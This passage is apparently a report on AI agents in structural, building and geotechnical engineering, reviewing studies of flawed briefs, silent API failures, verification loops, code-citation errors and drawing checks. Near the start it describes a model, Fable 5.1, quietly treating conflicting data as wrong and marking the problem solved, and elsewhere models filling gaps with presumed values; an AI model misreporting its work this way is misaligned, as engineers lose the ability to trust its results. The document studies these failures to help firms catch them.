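Fable 5.1's numbers are correct for the loads and bed in the problem, but it produced them by treating one piece of data as wrong, and on a real site it isn't obvious which piece is wrong. Somebody may have read the gauge with the wrong sign. Or the measurement may be right and the calculation may not match the actual beam, because the beam is bolted down or the heavy load stands somewhere else. Someone has to go and look, but they have no reason to if the problem is marked "solved".

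### Giving the model a way to object

Yang and Wang then retested four of the Anthropic models after changing the status field. They replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. The figures before each arrow come from a new run with the original field.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
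|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new field raised rejection significantly in three of the models, but three also solved fewer valid problems. Half of the problems in this test were impossible, and a firm's briefs are surely better than that, so the loss matters more in practice than the last column suggests. If one brief in twenty were impossible, Opus 4.8 with the original field would accept 35 impossible briefs out of 1,000 and fail on another 190 valid ones without rejecting them, making 225 errors in all. With the new field, it would accept no impossible briefs but fail on 285 valid ones. The new field would reduce total errors only if more than about one brief in eight were impossible. The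 counts are small and the problems unusually hard, so the exact break-even point means little, but a firm shouldn't assume that a prompt which catches more flaws is better overall.

One way around this is to ask the model only to check the brief, then ask it to solve the problem in a second request if the brief passes. Yang and Wang didn't test that combination, but they did tell five models to check the statement first on nine of the pairs. The models rejected the flawed problem in 43 of 45 runs, compared with 18 in earlier runs without the instruction, and they rejected no valid problems. The second request costs little compared with an engineer's time.

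The results also weren't stable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three early runs, then only 12 about a day later with the same prompts. It is unclear from the data whether Anthropic had changed the model or the answers just vary that much. The test was limited to text, with no drawings or tools. Yang and Wang also chose the harder problem types partly because Sonnet 5 failed on them, which makes that model look worse than it might elsewhere.

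### Briefs that are wrong but possible

An error is harder to notice when an agent misreads a brief and produces a solvable problem than when the brief itself is impossible. Yang and Wang (2026) studied such misreadings in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*. Their agent turned 50 written briefs into inputs for software that works out where to put material in a part to make it as stiff as possible. An agent can, for instance, add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody asked for, or fix a support in a direction that the engineer meant to leave free. The solver then runs normally and produces a good design, but for a different part from the one the engineer described.

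When the agent got tools for building the geometry, its correct outcomes rose from 37 to 44 of 50, but it also delivered more wrong specifications as finished, probably because the tools removed the invalid shapes, such as cylinders of zero length, that had made some bad attempts easy to spot. All the wrong specifications passed the automatic rules that test whether a problem is fit to solve. Letting the agent ask questions corrected the main model's remaining errors, but the answers came from a stored list of correct facts. The agent also asked many questions about briefs that were already complete, which might well lead a busy engineer to stop answering carefully.

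Missing data is harder still, because the person writing the brief often doesn't know what the model lacks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model can fill such a gap with a presumed value, give a confident answer, and carry the value through every later step of a conversation. If a brief for a cable omits the number of other cables sharing the tray, the agent may assume there are none, and the cable will then run hotter than calculated.

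### Bad data from tools

An agent with a good brief can still get wrong data from its tools. Agents get much of their data through programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another. A broken interface usually returns an error message, but some return a plausible wrong answer instead. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested for these silent failures by sending requests with small mistakes to 15 public interfaces for research data. Eleven failed silently on at least one request. Ten ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong. The ChEMBL database returned a count of 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. Six of the 14 interfaces that they could test with requests for long lists returned fewer records than requested, with no error.

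None of these was an engineering system, but the same faults would do harm in one. If a building's load list has 312 items and the interface returns only the first 100, an agent could add up just those loads and size the supply too small.

The researchers then planted faults in their own test services, where they knew the right answers, and asked questions such as how many of 400 records met two conditions. Seven openly available models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. When the prompt warned that a count had failed a check, 70.1% were still wrong, although many replies mentioned the warning. When the prompt included both the warning and the option to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%. The option without the warning left 73.3% wrong. An option to report doubt therefore needs to come with evidence of a fault, such as a failed check, because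 nothing else signals a problem when the wrong number looks normal.

The average of 18.2% covers models that ranged from 0% to 59%. Newer models varied too. With both the warning and the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 89.4% wrong to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only went from 59.0% to 45.1%. Having the software withhold any count that failed the check worked on every model, leaving 1.7% wrong on the open models and no more than 1.4% on the three from OpenAI. The open models then mostly gave no count, which is inconvenient, but the user can see that it is missing.

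The check is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent queries a maintenance database for the number of transformers in one building that are overdue for an oil test, and gets 40. The software then requests the number that are *not* overdue and the total number. If both answers are also 40, the database did not apply the "overdue" condition, because the first two counts should add up to the total. The sum can also fail without a fault if some transformers have no test date, since they fall into neither group. Maintenance records often have blanks like this, so a firm would need to count them separately. The check also misses faults that keep the sum intact. On six new types of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote later, the method only cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

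An easier fix is to reject any filter name that isn't on the interface's published list. On nine of the real interfaces, the open models were right 92.1% of the time when the documentation was accurate, but wrong 89.8% of the time when it had one filter name slightly wrong. Rejecting unlisted names cut the wrong answers to 21.0%. Before connecting an agent to a load list or an asset register, someone should send a few queries with known answers and check that a misspelt filter produces an error.

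### The Institution of Structural Engineers' six principles

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* has a companion document on language models, with six principles for engineers who write prompts:

1. Expect the work of an inexperienced junior.
2. Give the context: the field, the country, the type of structure and its materials, and for a historic building its age and the reason for the alteration.
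3. Break the task into steps, such as the shear capacity of a column instead of the whole column design.
4. Say what the output should look like, with standard, clause and equation numbers and a definition of every parameter.
5. Tell the model which responsibilities remain human.
6. Review the answer, check that the references are real, and challenge it.

The advice on context and references doesn't depend much on how good the model is. A model that isn't told the country or which edition of the Eurocodes applies may pick the wrong one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) studies the same mistake in legal work. It sorts errors by whether the model cited the old version of a law instead of the new one or the reverse, and counts an answer that cites both as wrong. An engineering firm should also count an answer that cites two editions as wrong, since it leaves the reader to choose between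 them.

Checking that a reference is real has to include reading the cited clause. In *Place Matters* (2025), which tested AI models on legal questions in several cities, only 0.5% of the answers named a law that didn't exist. The other inventions were section numbers that weren't in the law and wrong summaries of what the law said. A checker who only confirms that a standard exists would miss nearly all of these errors. Today's models may well do better than the 2025 models tested, but looking up a clause takes only a minute.

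The fifth principle is the most outdated. The Institution of Structural Engineers says that models can't reliably perform calculations, and advises telling them to describe the method and leave the working to a person. Its evidence is GPT-4's answer to a question about the reliability of language models, which the Institution checked and edited in June 2025. That was weak evidence even then, because a model's description of its own abilities doesn't measure them. Seven of the models in the impossible-problem study solved at least 22 of 25 hard problems with no calculator or code, though two solved none. There is still good reason to run the numbers in ordinary calculation software, because its results are repeatable.

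The first principle, that models are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help, is now only partly true. The agent in the study of 50 briefs asked too many questions once it had a way to ask them. The bigger gap is that none of the six principles tells the engineer to check whether the data in the prompt can all be true, or to give the model a way of reporting that they can't. The sixth comes closest, but it applies to the answer. (The same document tells firms not to rely on a language model as an independent checker.)

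### What goes into the brief

For the footing in the opening example, a usable brief would include lines like these.

| Item | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verified inputs | Borehole 3, log revision C; the project engineer compared it with the driller's record on 2 October | The agent uses a superseded log |
| Code and place | Eurocode 7, first generation, with the UK National Annex | A rule from another edition or country |
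| Units | Loads in kilonewtons, without safety factors; lengths in metres | Safety factors applied twice or not at all |
| Datum | Levels in metres above Ordnance Datum, the British reference for heights. Ground was at 52.3 during drilling and is at 53.8 now. Top of gravel at 48.3 | Footings 1.5 metres too high |
| Known gaps | No groundwater reading. Do not assume one; ask | A presumed value that nobody sees |
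| Status | "Complete", "complete, but I changed or assumed something", or "stopped: the brief is flawed or incomplete" | A repaired problem filed as solved |

The first line takes the most work, and an engineer has to do it because an agent that checks a brief only against itself can't discover that the log is out of date. The engineer should also write down a rough expected answer before sending the brief. This takes a few minutes, and the beam example shows how much an engineer can learn from one line of arithmetic.

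The middle status is for replies like Fable 5.1's, which fit neither "solved" nor "cannot solve". Nobody in these studies tried it, so a firm would have to check whether its model uses it properly. Whatever the status, the person who wrote the brief should read the whole reply, including the notes, before anyone uses the numbers, because the model may pick the wrong one. Project software that files everything marked "complete" straight into the calculation folder would have filed all 11 of the repaired problems.

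A firm can test its template before relying on it. It takes a finished job with a known answer and makes a copy with one input changed so that the data conflict, for example by putting the groundwater above ground level on a site that has never flooded. It then runs both versions several times, because one run of Opus 5 would have been a poor guide to the next. The agent should object to the altered copy and still solve the original. The firm should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or someone edits the template.

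## Building design: calculations, drawings and code compliance

A correct brief can be out of date a week after an engineer sends it, because architects keep changing a building while its structural engineers work on it. Suppose a floor beam spans 8 metres and carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The permanent (dead) load is 4 kilopascals (kPa). The brief describes the room as an office, so the imposed load, which covers people, furniture and other movable items, is 2.5 kPa. The architect has since turned the room into a file store, which needs 7.5 kPa, but nobody has told the AI agent that sizes the beam.

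| Step | Office, as in the brief | File store, as on the latest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load per metre of beam | 4 × 3 = 12 kN/m | 4 × 3 = 12 kN/m |
| Imposed load per metre of beam | 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 kN/m | 7.5 × 3 = 22.5 kN/m |
| Total with safety factors | 1.35 × 12 + 1.5 × 7.5 = 27.45 kN/m | 1.35 × 12 + 1.5 × 22.5 = 49.95 kN/m |
| Bending moment (load × span² / 8) | 220 kNm | 400 kNm |

The bending moment determines how strong the beam has to be. Every line of the office calculation is right, so a checker who only follows the arithmetic will pass a beam with little more than half the strength it needs. Even without safety factors, a full file store produces (12 + 22.5) × 8² / 8 = 276 kNm, a quarter more than the design moment. Beams often have spare strength, for instance because a limit on sagging requires a deeper section, so this floor might not collapse. But it lacks the safety margin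 the code requires, and the columns and footings below were designed for the same wrong load.

A graduate in the same office might hear about the file store, but an agent has only the brief and whatever files it opens. Comparing the loads with the room names on the architect's latest plan would reveal the error, but a premise check would not, as with the footing on the raised site. A firm can list its loads by room number, with the drawing revision they came from, and use ordinary software to flag any room whose name has changed since.

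### Few errors are in the arithmetic

The beam example is typical in that the arithmetic isn't the problem. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields, including 13 tasks in structural design. Because a design task can have many acceptable answers, software, often a simulation, checked whether each design met the requirements. The researchers then sorted the failures of three models by hand. Pure calculation errors made up only 6% to 9% of failures, while missing engineering knowledge and breaches of limits stated in the task together made up 55% to 67%. Most of the rest came from applying a textbook solution that didn't fit or inventing something, such as an equation.

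A checker who spends an hour repeating the sums is therefore probably checking the wrong thing. It would be better to list the limits in the brief and test the design against each one, starting with those that a textbook problem wouldn't contain. For example, the architect may allow only 450 millimetres for the depth of a beam because a duct runs beneath it, so a 533-millimetre beam wouldn't fit even if it passed every strength check.

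The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the attempts, and the best score on the structural tasks was 50%. These scores are surely out of date, given how well the models in the impossible-problem study solved hard mechanics problems this autumn. The mix of errors may have changed too. Arithmetic is probably even less of a problem now, because agents can leave it to calculation software.

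### Analysis models that run but are wrong

Structural engineers usually calculate the forces in a whole frame with finite-element software, which divides the structure into elements joined at points called nodes. An AI agent can write the input file, and the software solves whatever structure the file describes.

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two general models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models worked from written descriptions of 20 frames and wrote ten scripts per frame for each of three analysis programs. A script counted as correct only if its diagrams of the internal forces matched a reference solution.

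In OpenSees, an open-source program, 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran but only 18% were correct, so about a third of all its scripts ran normally and gave wrong forces. Gemini 3 Pro got 79% right, and all of its scripts that ran were correct. Neither model produced a correct file for the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS, mostly because of their strict format rules. Those failures are less dangerous, since an engineer will notice a file that won't import.

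In one wrong model, GPT-5.2 ran a beam across the full width of a frame at a storey the middle bay didn't have. In others it connected the supports to each other or left out nodes. A drawing of the model would show these errors, and adding up the loads by hand might too. Suppose the real beams total 60 metres and carry 20 kN/m, for a load of 1,200 kN. If the model has an extra 6 metres of loaded beam, its supports will carry 1,320 kN. The total won't reveal a column that is too stiff or a base that can't rotate when it should, because these errors change how the load is distributed but not its total. To find them, the checker needs to look at the deflected shape and the forces at the supports.

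Geng and colleagues' own system did much better, getting 98% to 100% correct on the three programs. It used smaller open models and split the work between one group of agents that worked out the geometry, supports and loads and another that translated the result for each program. The comparison favours their system because its agents had the syntax rules for each program in their instructions. The general models also had to write each script in one go. An agent that can run the program will see an import error and fix it, but it won't get an error message for a beam in the wrong place. All the frames were rectangular and their descriptions followed a fixed template, so the results may not carry over to a building with sloping columns.

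It also helps if the agent leaves files that someone else can run. *StructureClaw* (2026) tests whether an agent's files are consistent with each other and form an executable chain of evidence. It does not claim that the agent is competent to design alone.

### Three layers of verification

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks. Language models turn a written request into a design for a beam, truss or frame, and ordinary software tests the design in three layers.

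1. **Engine accuracy.** The analysis program has to solve ten standard problems, two for each type of structure. Its answers for simple beams must be within 1% of the textbook formula. For more complex structures, they must be within 2% to 3% of a reference, usually from a separate program, ANSYS. Any change to the engine has to pass these tests again.
2. **Model construction.** Before each analysis, the software confirms that the model has nodes, at least one restrained direction and a load. It then shows the user a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for approval.
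3. **Code compliance.** After the analysis, the software compares the results with code limits on deflection, stress and slenderness. A simply supported beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, which is 32 millimetres for an 8-metre beam.

If a design fails the third layer, the language model receives the size of the breach and a direction for fixing it, such as "increase the section height", then tries again, up to ten times. A second loop then adjusts compliant designs to improve a score for safety, economy and other qualities.

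Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases with DeepSeek V4. Without the repair loops, 56.8% of the designs complied, and adding more agents didn't change that. With the loops, 98.6% of 440 runs complied. The six or so failures were all frames with unsuitable layouts, which the loops couldn't change, and the system marked them as failed. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five of the cases made no detectable difference. Feedback also helped in Guo and colleagues' test, where o3 reached almost 60% after ten rounds in which it was given the evaluation results.

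These are good results, but "complied" means the design met the limits programmed into the third layer. A design can pass all three layers and still be wrong for the building, as the last three rows of this table show.

| Error | What finds it |
|---|---|
| A bug in how the program calculates deflection | Engine accuracy |
| No load on the model | Model construction |
| A beam too shallow for its load | Code compliance |
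| Beam ends entered as fixed when the real connections let them rotate | Only a user who notices it in the drawing |
| An office load in a room that is now a file store | Only a user who knows that the room has changed |
| Limits from a superseded edition of the code | Nothing |

Wrongly modelling the ends of an evenly loaded beam as fixed, when they are free to rotate, cuts its calculated sag to a fifth, so the beam appears stiffer than it is. In the file store example, the engine solves the beam correctly, the model has supports and a load, and the stress and deflection are acceptable at 2.5 kPa, but none of this tests whether 2.5 kPa is the right load. The second loop doesn't check the span or load either, because it holds both constant while it adjusts the design. For the problem in the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues list version control of their code library as future work.

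The system could catch the wrong load only when the user approves the drawing, and the main experiment didn't test that step because a script gave the user's replies. A separate test used 33 awkward requests, including some with vague, conflicting or missing data. Three failed at first, and all passed after the researchers fixed the causes, but that isn't strong evidence that the system would handle requests they hadn't seen. Handling vague or incomplete requests doesn't show that the system would catch an outdated room use in a clear, complete brief. A firm that copies the three layers also needs a check that traces each load, span and support back to the current drawings.

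### Letting a language model judge compliance

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a second model, instead of an analysis, decides whether a design complies. They built a system for whole buildings, similar to Luo and colleagues', in which a language model proposes changes and only a physics program can accept the design. They then replaced the physics program with a language model that was given the brief, the code limits and the dimensions.

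The judge accepted 49% of the designs, but only 21% complied, and 58% of its acceptances were wrong. A stronger judge was wrong 57% of the time. Neither judge saw any analysis results, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell how far a tower sways in the wind from its dimensions alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a model would perform if it read the output of a proper analysis. But an architect who pastes a list of member sizes into a chatbot and asks whether the design complies is giving it the same task, without the analysis results needed to do it.

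The physics program also missed some design faults. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of the designs passed the checks inside the loop, but only 36% also passed separate earthquake and wind simulations and a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. The system had made columns so thick that the beams between them were too short for their depth. All the systems that Jiang and colleagues tested, including general coding agents, returned designs that broke this rule. Adding the rule to the loop raised the share of designs that passed everything to 45%.

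The typical error in member sizing is a design that passes every check in the software but breaks a rule the software doesn't check. To catch such errors, a firm needs a list of the clauses its software covers, and an engineer has to check the rest separately. Running more simulations helps less than it seems if they all use the same model of the building, as those in *Vibe Building* did, because a mistake in that model affects all of them.

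These results date from October 2026 but come from four relatively cheap or openly available models, so stronger models may choose better designs. A firm may not need a language model for sizing alone. On 59 buildings that needed no layout change, an exhaustive search by ordinary software found acceptable sizes just as often as the system with a language model, though the search's designs did worse in the wind simulations.

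### Layouts and escape routes

An architect's layout has to satisfy rules about numbers, such as the width of a door, and rules about space, such as the route from a desk to an exit. Language models handle the numerical rules more reliably. Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review*, had a language model turn written requirements into rules that software could run on a building model. The language model succeeded every time for checks on a simple parameter, but only 20% to 60% of the time for rules that involved spatial reasoning. These percentages are rough because the study included only 20 trials in total.

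Suppose the code allows 35 metres of travel to an exit, and a desk is 24 metres along the building and 18 metres across it from the nearest exit. The straight-line distance is 30 metres, but the walking route along the corridors is 42. Software that checks the straight-line distance will wrongly pass this layout and every other floor with the same problem. A checker can catch the error by drawing the walking route from the worst position on each floor, measuring it and comparing the result with the software's figure.

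Room layouts can fail in a similar way. An agent may produce rooms with the right areas in the right order and still leave one that people can only enter through another tenant's space. Every room looks correct in the schedule, but a reviewer can find the problem by tracing a route out of each room, treating the doors that will be locked at night as locked.

### One fire rating from two codes

Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) gives an example of a model getting a code requirement wrong. An architect has to establish how long a building's structural frame must resist fire. A language model writes the code study and cites a provision that doesn't exist in the applicable edition, having combined the base code with an amendment from another jurisdiction. The firm is working to a deadline, nobody is assigned to trace the citation, and the architect seals the drawing set without reading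 the provision. The permit is granted. Months later, an examiner, a contractor or an expert in a dispute looks up the provision and discovers the error.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the base code requires two hours of fire resistance, but another city's amendment accepts one hour in buildings with sprinklers. If the code study cites the base code's section number for a one-hour requirement, a checker who confirms only that the section exists will miss the error, and the contractor will install one-hour protection instead of the required two. The checker has to consult the adopted edition and the local amendments, and copy the governing sentence into the study with its edition and date.

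Research on other kinds of law suggests that mixing up the rules of different jurisdictions is a known weakness of AI models. *CrossLex* (2026), which tests models on the law of China, California and Germany, treats confusing jurisdictions and swapping their rules as recurring failures. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests whether models apply European data protection rules to Saudi law, or the reverse.

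Giving a model a database of local rules helps only if someone has worked out which ones apply. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) presents a searchable collection of American local law with one code for each county, taken from either the county or its largest municipality. It warns that the collection doesn't determine which rule governs a particular plot. A model could therefore accurately quote an ordinance that doesn't apply to the site.

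Even the right edition may contain a mistake that its publisher has since corrected. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models, with no documents to consult, 59 questions whose answers changed when European lawmakers corrected a published text. The models gave neither version in 57% of their answers and the uncorrected version in 45% of the rest. The models reported not knowing the answer only once in 295 responses. Some of the models were fairly small, though size made no visible difference. Building codes also have corrections, so a firm should give the agent the corrected text rather than rely on what the agent learned in training.

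The format of the code also matters, because fire ratings are often in tables. *AECBench* (2025) tested models on 23 kinds of task in architecture, engineering and construction, ranging from recalling facts to applying them, and found that interpreting tables in building codes was one of the models' clear weaknesses. A model that reads one row too low returns a real rating for the wrong type of building. Newer models probably read tables better. A checker can still find this error in a minute by opening the table and writing down the row and column.

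### Specifications and drawings

A specification lists the materials the contractor must supply and the standards and workmanship the work must meet. Legal 500 mentions a specification that cites a withdrawn standard. A model can easily make this mistake because older project documents contain many such references. Someone has to look up each standard in its publisher's catalogue, since the specification itself won't show the error, and confirm that the standard was current when the specification was issued or that the contract calls for an older edition.

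The specification also has to agree with the drawings. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), a different test from *AECBench*, measured how well agents find such conflicts. It used drawings and other documents from real public projects, often with mistakes that experts had planted. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of the 196 tasks once in each setup. With ordinary tools, the models scored 26 to 55 out of 100 on conflicts between specifications and drawings.

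The agents did worse when they had to look at the drawing itself. A callout is a note with a line pointing to part of a drawing. The agents scored 100% when the text alone showed that a callout was wrong, but only 5% when they had to follow the line and recognise what it pointed to, and nearly all of that 5% came from Sonnet 4.6. There were only 12 faulty callouts, two of them detectable from the text, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. In 77% of runs, the agents converted the drawing to plain text, which loses the positions of the lines. They often looked at images too, but could not interpret them well enough.

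An agent that checks drawings by comparing text can miss a callout that points to the wrong object. If a note reading "60-minute fire door" points to an ordinary door next to the correct one, the wording is still right and the door schedule may list a 60-minute door, so the agent finds no error. For now, a person should check what every callout points to on the sheets that show fire protection or structural connections. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this test, and a firm could test whether they do better by moving a few callouts on an old drawing and asking the agent to find them.

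Checking contractors' submittals was the hardest task in the set, with a best score of 23. The agents tended to report problems that weren't there. A reviewer who has to dismiss many false alarms may start to skim the list and miss the real defects.

Specialized software for reading drawings raised the best score on specification conflicts from 55 to 72 but slightly lowered the average score on callouts. Three of the four authors work for Nomic, which makes the software, so a buyer should repeat the test on its own projects. To their credit, the authors also reported the tasks on which the software didn't help.

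## Ground investigation and geotechnical design

An AI agent can produce a smooth, believable picture of the ground that is wrong, and ground engineers seldom have a reference to check it against. Nobody sees most of the ground under a site before construction, and the building then covers it. By contrast, a checker can look up a doubtful fire rating in the code or compare a doubtful callout with the drawing.

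### From boreholes to a ground model

A geological firm starts with maps, old reports and the site's history. A valley that once held a glacier, for instance, may have soft lake clay under firm gravel. During drilling, the driller notes where water comes in, and the crew may hammer a tube into the bottom of the borehole and count the blows to get a rough measure of the soil's density.

Once the logs and laboratory results are in, a geologist decides which layers continue from one borehole to another and draws the boundaries between layers. An engineer then gives each layer a few numbers, such as its unit weight (weight per cubic metre), its friction angle (a measure of how strongly the grains resist sliding over each other) and its cohesion (strength that doesn't depend on pressure). The engineer can use these to check whether a slope will slide or calculate how wide a foundation needs to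 be. Tailings dams, which hold back the ground-up waste from mines, are harder to analyse because a mine raises its dam in stages over many years, so the load on the ground keeps growing long after drilling has finished.

Suppose a firm drills six boreholes, each 100 millimetres wide, on a site of 50 by 60 metres. The boreholes cover about one part in 64,000 of the site's area, and the rest of the ground model is interpolated. If one borehole meets clay at 6 metres and the next meets it at 8, software will usually draw a straight line between them, although an old stream channel may have cut through the clay halfway. A regular grid of boreholes 30 metres apart has a 91% chance of missing a round pocket of weak soil 10 metres across.

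A geological model drawn by AI may look like a geologist's work and still be wrong. *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (Fan, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drew geological cross-sections from a few boreholes that closely matched those of human experts. This is encouraging for drafting, but the experts couldn't see between the boreholes either, so the match is little evidence that the cross-sections are correct there.

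### Where an agent can go wrong

Many old borehole logs exist only as scans, some handwritten. If an agent misreads a blow count of 4 as 14, it will classify loose sand as medium dense, and neither number would look unusual. Specialised training can help. Fan and colleagues report that GEOBERTje, a small Dutch language model trained on borehole descriptions, classified the descriptions by soil and rock type better than GPT-4 did. But poor images can still cause errors. *Breakout-picker* (2026) presents software that marks where rock has broken away in acoustic images of borehole walls. Although designed to reduce false positives, it still produced some on blurrier images from another site, possibly because its training examples were too few and too similar. A firm that tests an agent on clean, recent logs therefore won't learn much about how well it reads photocopies from the 1970s.

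An agent also has to simplify the ground model, since one with forty layers is too detailed for design. Suppose a borehole passes through 5.7 metres of firm clay with a strength of 60 kPa and 0.3 metres of very soft clay with a strength of 15 kPa. If the agent merges them, the average strength is 58 kPa, which looks like firm clay. But a slope would slide along the thin layer, where the strength is about a quarter of the average.

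An agent that copies columns into a table can easily lose remarks about groundwater, because they are often written in the margin. Blanks are also risky because an empty water column doesn't mean that the ground is dry. A driller who flushes the hole with water may not be able to tell where groundwater came in.

When a log lacks a strength value, an agent may fill in a typical one. Fan and colleagues warn that a model without enough context can produce unrealistic soil values. A realistic value from the wrong site is probably worse, since nobody will question it. Geoscientists Canada's *Insights into the Usage of AI Tools for Professional Geoscientists* (2025) points out that geoscientists often look for anomalies, the "least likely", while language models generate the "most likely". The comparison is a little loose, because the most likely text isn't the same as the most likely ground, but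 it describes this error well. A textbook friction angle for clay can be more than twice the real one if an earlier slide has left a polished surface in the clay.

An agent can also extend a ground model past its data. If the boreholes stop at 15 metres, the model should stop there too, or at least show anything deeper in a different colour. Synthetic data make this kind of extrapolation harder to notice, because they look the same as measurements once somebody has pasted them into a spreadsheet. In one study that Fan and colleagues survey, ChatGPT generated synthetic measurements to enlarge a small dataset on ground movement beside excavations. The synthetic values agreed closely with field readings in a Sydney sandstone, but they might not in another rock.

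### One remark about groundwater

Suppose a log for a sandy hillside includes the remark "water seeping from slope face after rain", and the agent leaves it out. The engineer wants to know whether a sheet of soil could slide down the hill along a plane parallel to the surface. For a slope that is long compared with the depth of the sheet, the factor of safety is the strength along that plane divided by the stress pushing the soil downhill:

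FS = [c′ + (γ − m·γw) · z · cos²β · tan φ′] / (γ · z · sin β · cos β)

Here c′ is the cohesion, γ the unit weight of the soil, γw the unit weight of water (9.81 kN/m³), z the depth of the plane, β the angle of the slope and φ′ the friction angle. m is the fraction of the depth z that lies below the water table, with the water seeping parallel to the slope. Water pressure carries part of the soil's weight, so the grains press together less and friction falls, but the soil's full weight still pushes downhill.

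With no cohesion, the depth cancels out:

FS = (1 − m·γw/γ) × tan φ′ / tan β

A 20° slope in soil with a friction angle of 32° and a unit weight of 20 kN/m³ has a factor of safety of tan 32° / tan 20° = 1.72 when dry. With water at the surface, m is 1 and the factor is (1 − 9.81/20) × 1.72 = 0.87. A factor below 1 means the slope slides. The table shows factors between these two cases for a plane 3 metres deep, with the water pressure an instrument on the plane would measure.

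| Height of water above the plane | Water pressure on the plane | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (dry) | 0 kPa | 1.72 |
| 1.5 m | 13 kPa | 1.30 |
| 2.0 m | 17 kPa | 1.16 |
| 2.55 m | 22 kPa | 1.00 |
| 3.0 m (at the surface) | 26 kPa | 0.87 |

Every line of the dry calculation is correct, and the result easily passes the factor of safety of about 1.3 to 1.5 that engineers commonly want for a permanent slope. A fairly large error in the soil strength would do less harm, since lowering the friction angle from 32° to 26° only reduces the dry factor to 1.34.

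A firm can require the agent to list the assumed water level as an input and always run a second case with water at the surface. If only the dry case passes, somebody has to find out where the water is. The firm can also check whether the slope already exists. If it has stood for decades with water at the surface, a calculated factor of safety of 0.87 must be wrong too, perhaps because the soil has some cohesion.

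### Tests on geotechnical calculations

The best-known scores come from a 2024 test in which GPT-4 answered 391 questions from a geotechnical textbook, summarised in *Investigating the Potential of Large Language Model-Based Router Multi-Agent Architectures* (Youwai, Phim and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 got 28.9% right without guidance, 34% when it reasoned step by step, and 67% with instructions that addressed its known types of error. *GeoMCP* (Bekele, 2026) still cites unguided accuracy below 30%, apparently from the same test, but that figure is too old to show how current models perform.

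More recently, *Decision-Support and Modeling with Large Language Models for Geothermal Well Arrays* (2026) gave models a short quiz on geothermal energy, a neighbouring field. The most reliable models, Gemini, Claude and Grok, had a minimum accuracy of 85%, but a quiz on general knowledge of the field can't test whether a model has understood a particular site.

Youwai and colleagues ran their own test on 27 foundation problems, three times each. They compared single models with chains of agents acting as designer, reviewer and senior engineer, and with a system that sorted each problem by type and sent it to an agent with instructions for that type of calculation. The table gives average scores in percent.

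| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro, shallow foundations | Gemini 2.5 Pro, piles | Grok 3, shallow foundations | Grok 3, piles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 71 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| Designer, reviewer and senior engineer in sequence | 39 | 52 | 71 | 52 |
| The same roles, but the reviewer can send work back | 73 | 56 | 74 | 63 |
| Problem sorted first, then sent to a specialised agent | 83 | 84 | 95 | 91 |

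Adding a reviewing agent usually lowered the score, sometimes by more than 30 points. The reviewer in the simple sequence rewrote the design as well as scoring it, so it may have replaced right answers with wrong ones, though the scores can't prove that. The scores covered reasoning, handling of complex cases and format as well as accuracy, so a tidy report with a wrong footing design could still earn marks. The three-point gain from sorting Grok 3's pile problems means very little because there were so few problems.

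Choosing the wrong formula is a more lasting risk than bad arithmetic. In Bekele's example, a model is asked for a foundation's bearing capacity by Meyerhof's method but uses an expression from another method, 2(Nq + 1) tan φ′, with no sign of an error. At a friction angle of 32°, this gives a factor of 30.2, while Meyerhof's own expression, (Nq − 1) tan(1.4φ′), gives 22.0. For a long footing on the surface of dry sand, the calculated capacity would be 37% too high. Bekele attributes the first expression to Terzaghi, but textbooks usually credit it to Vesić, so an engineer checking such a formula needs the original publication.

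Bekele's remedy is to store each method in a "method card", a plain file with the equations, units, assumptions, limits of use and published source. The language model chooses a card and supplies the inputs, and ordinary software does the calculation and checks the units. Bekele validated the system against an official Eurocode 7 worked example. This is sensible because an engineer can check a card once and then reuse it, but it doesn't help if the model supplies a friction angle from the wrong layer.

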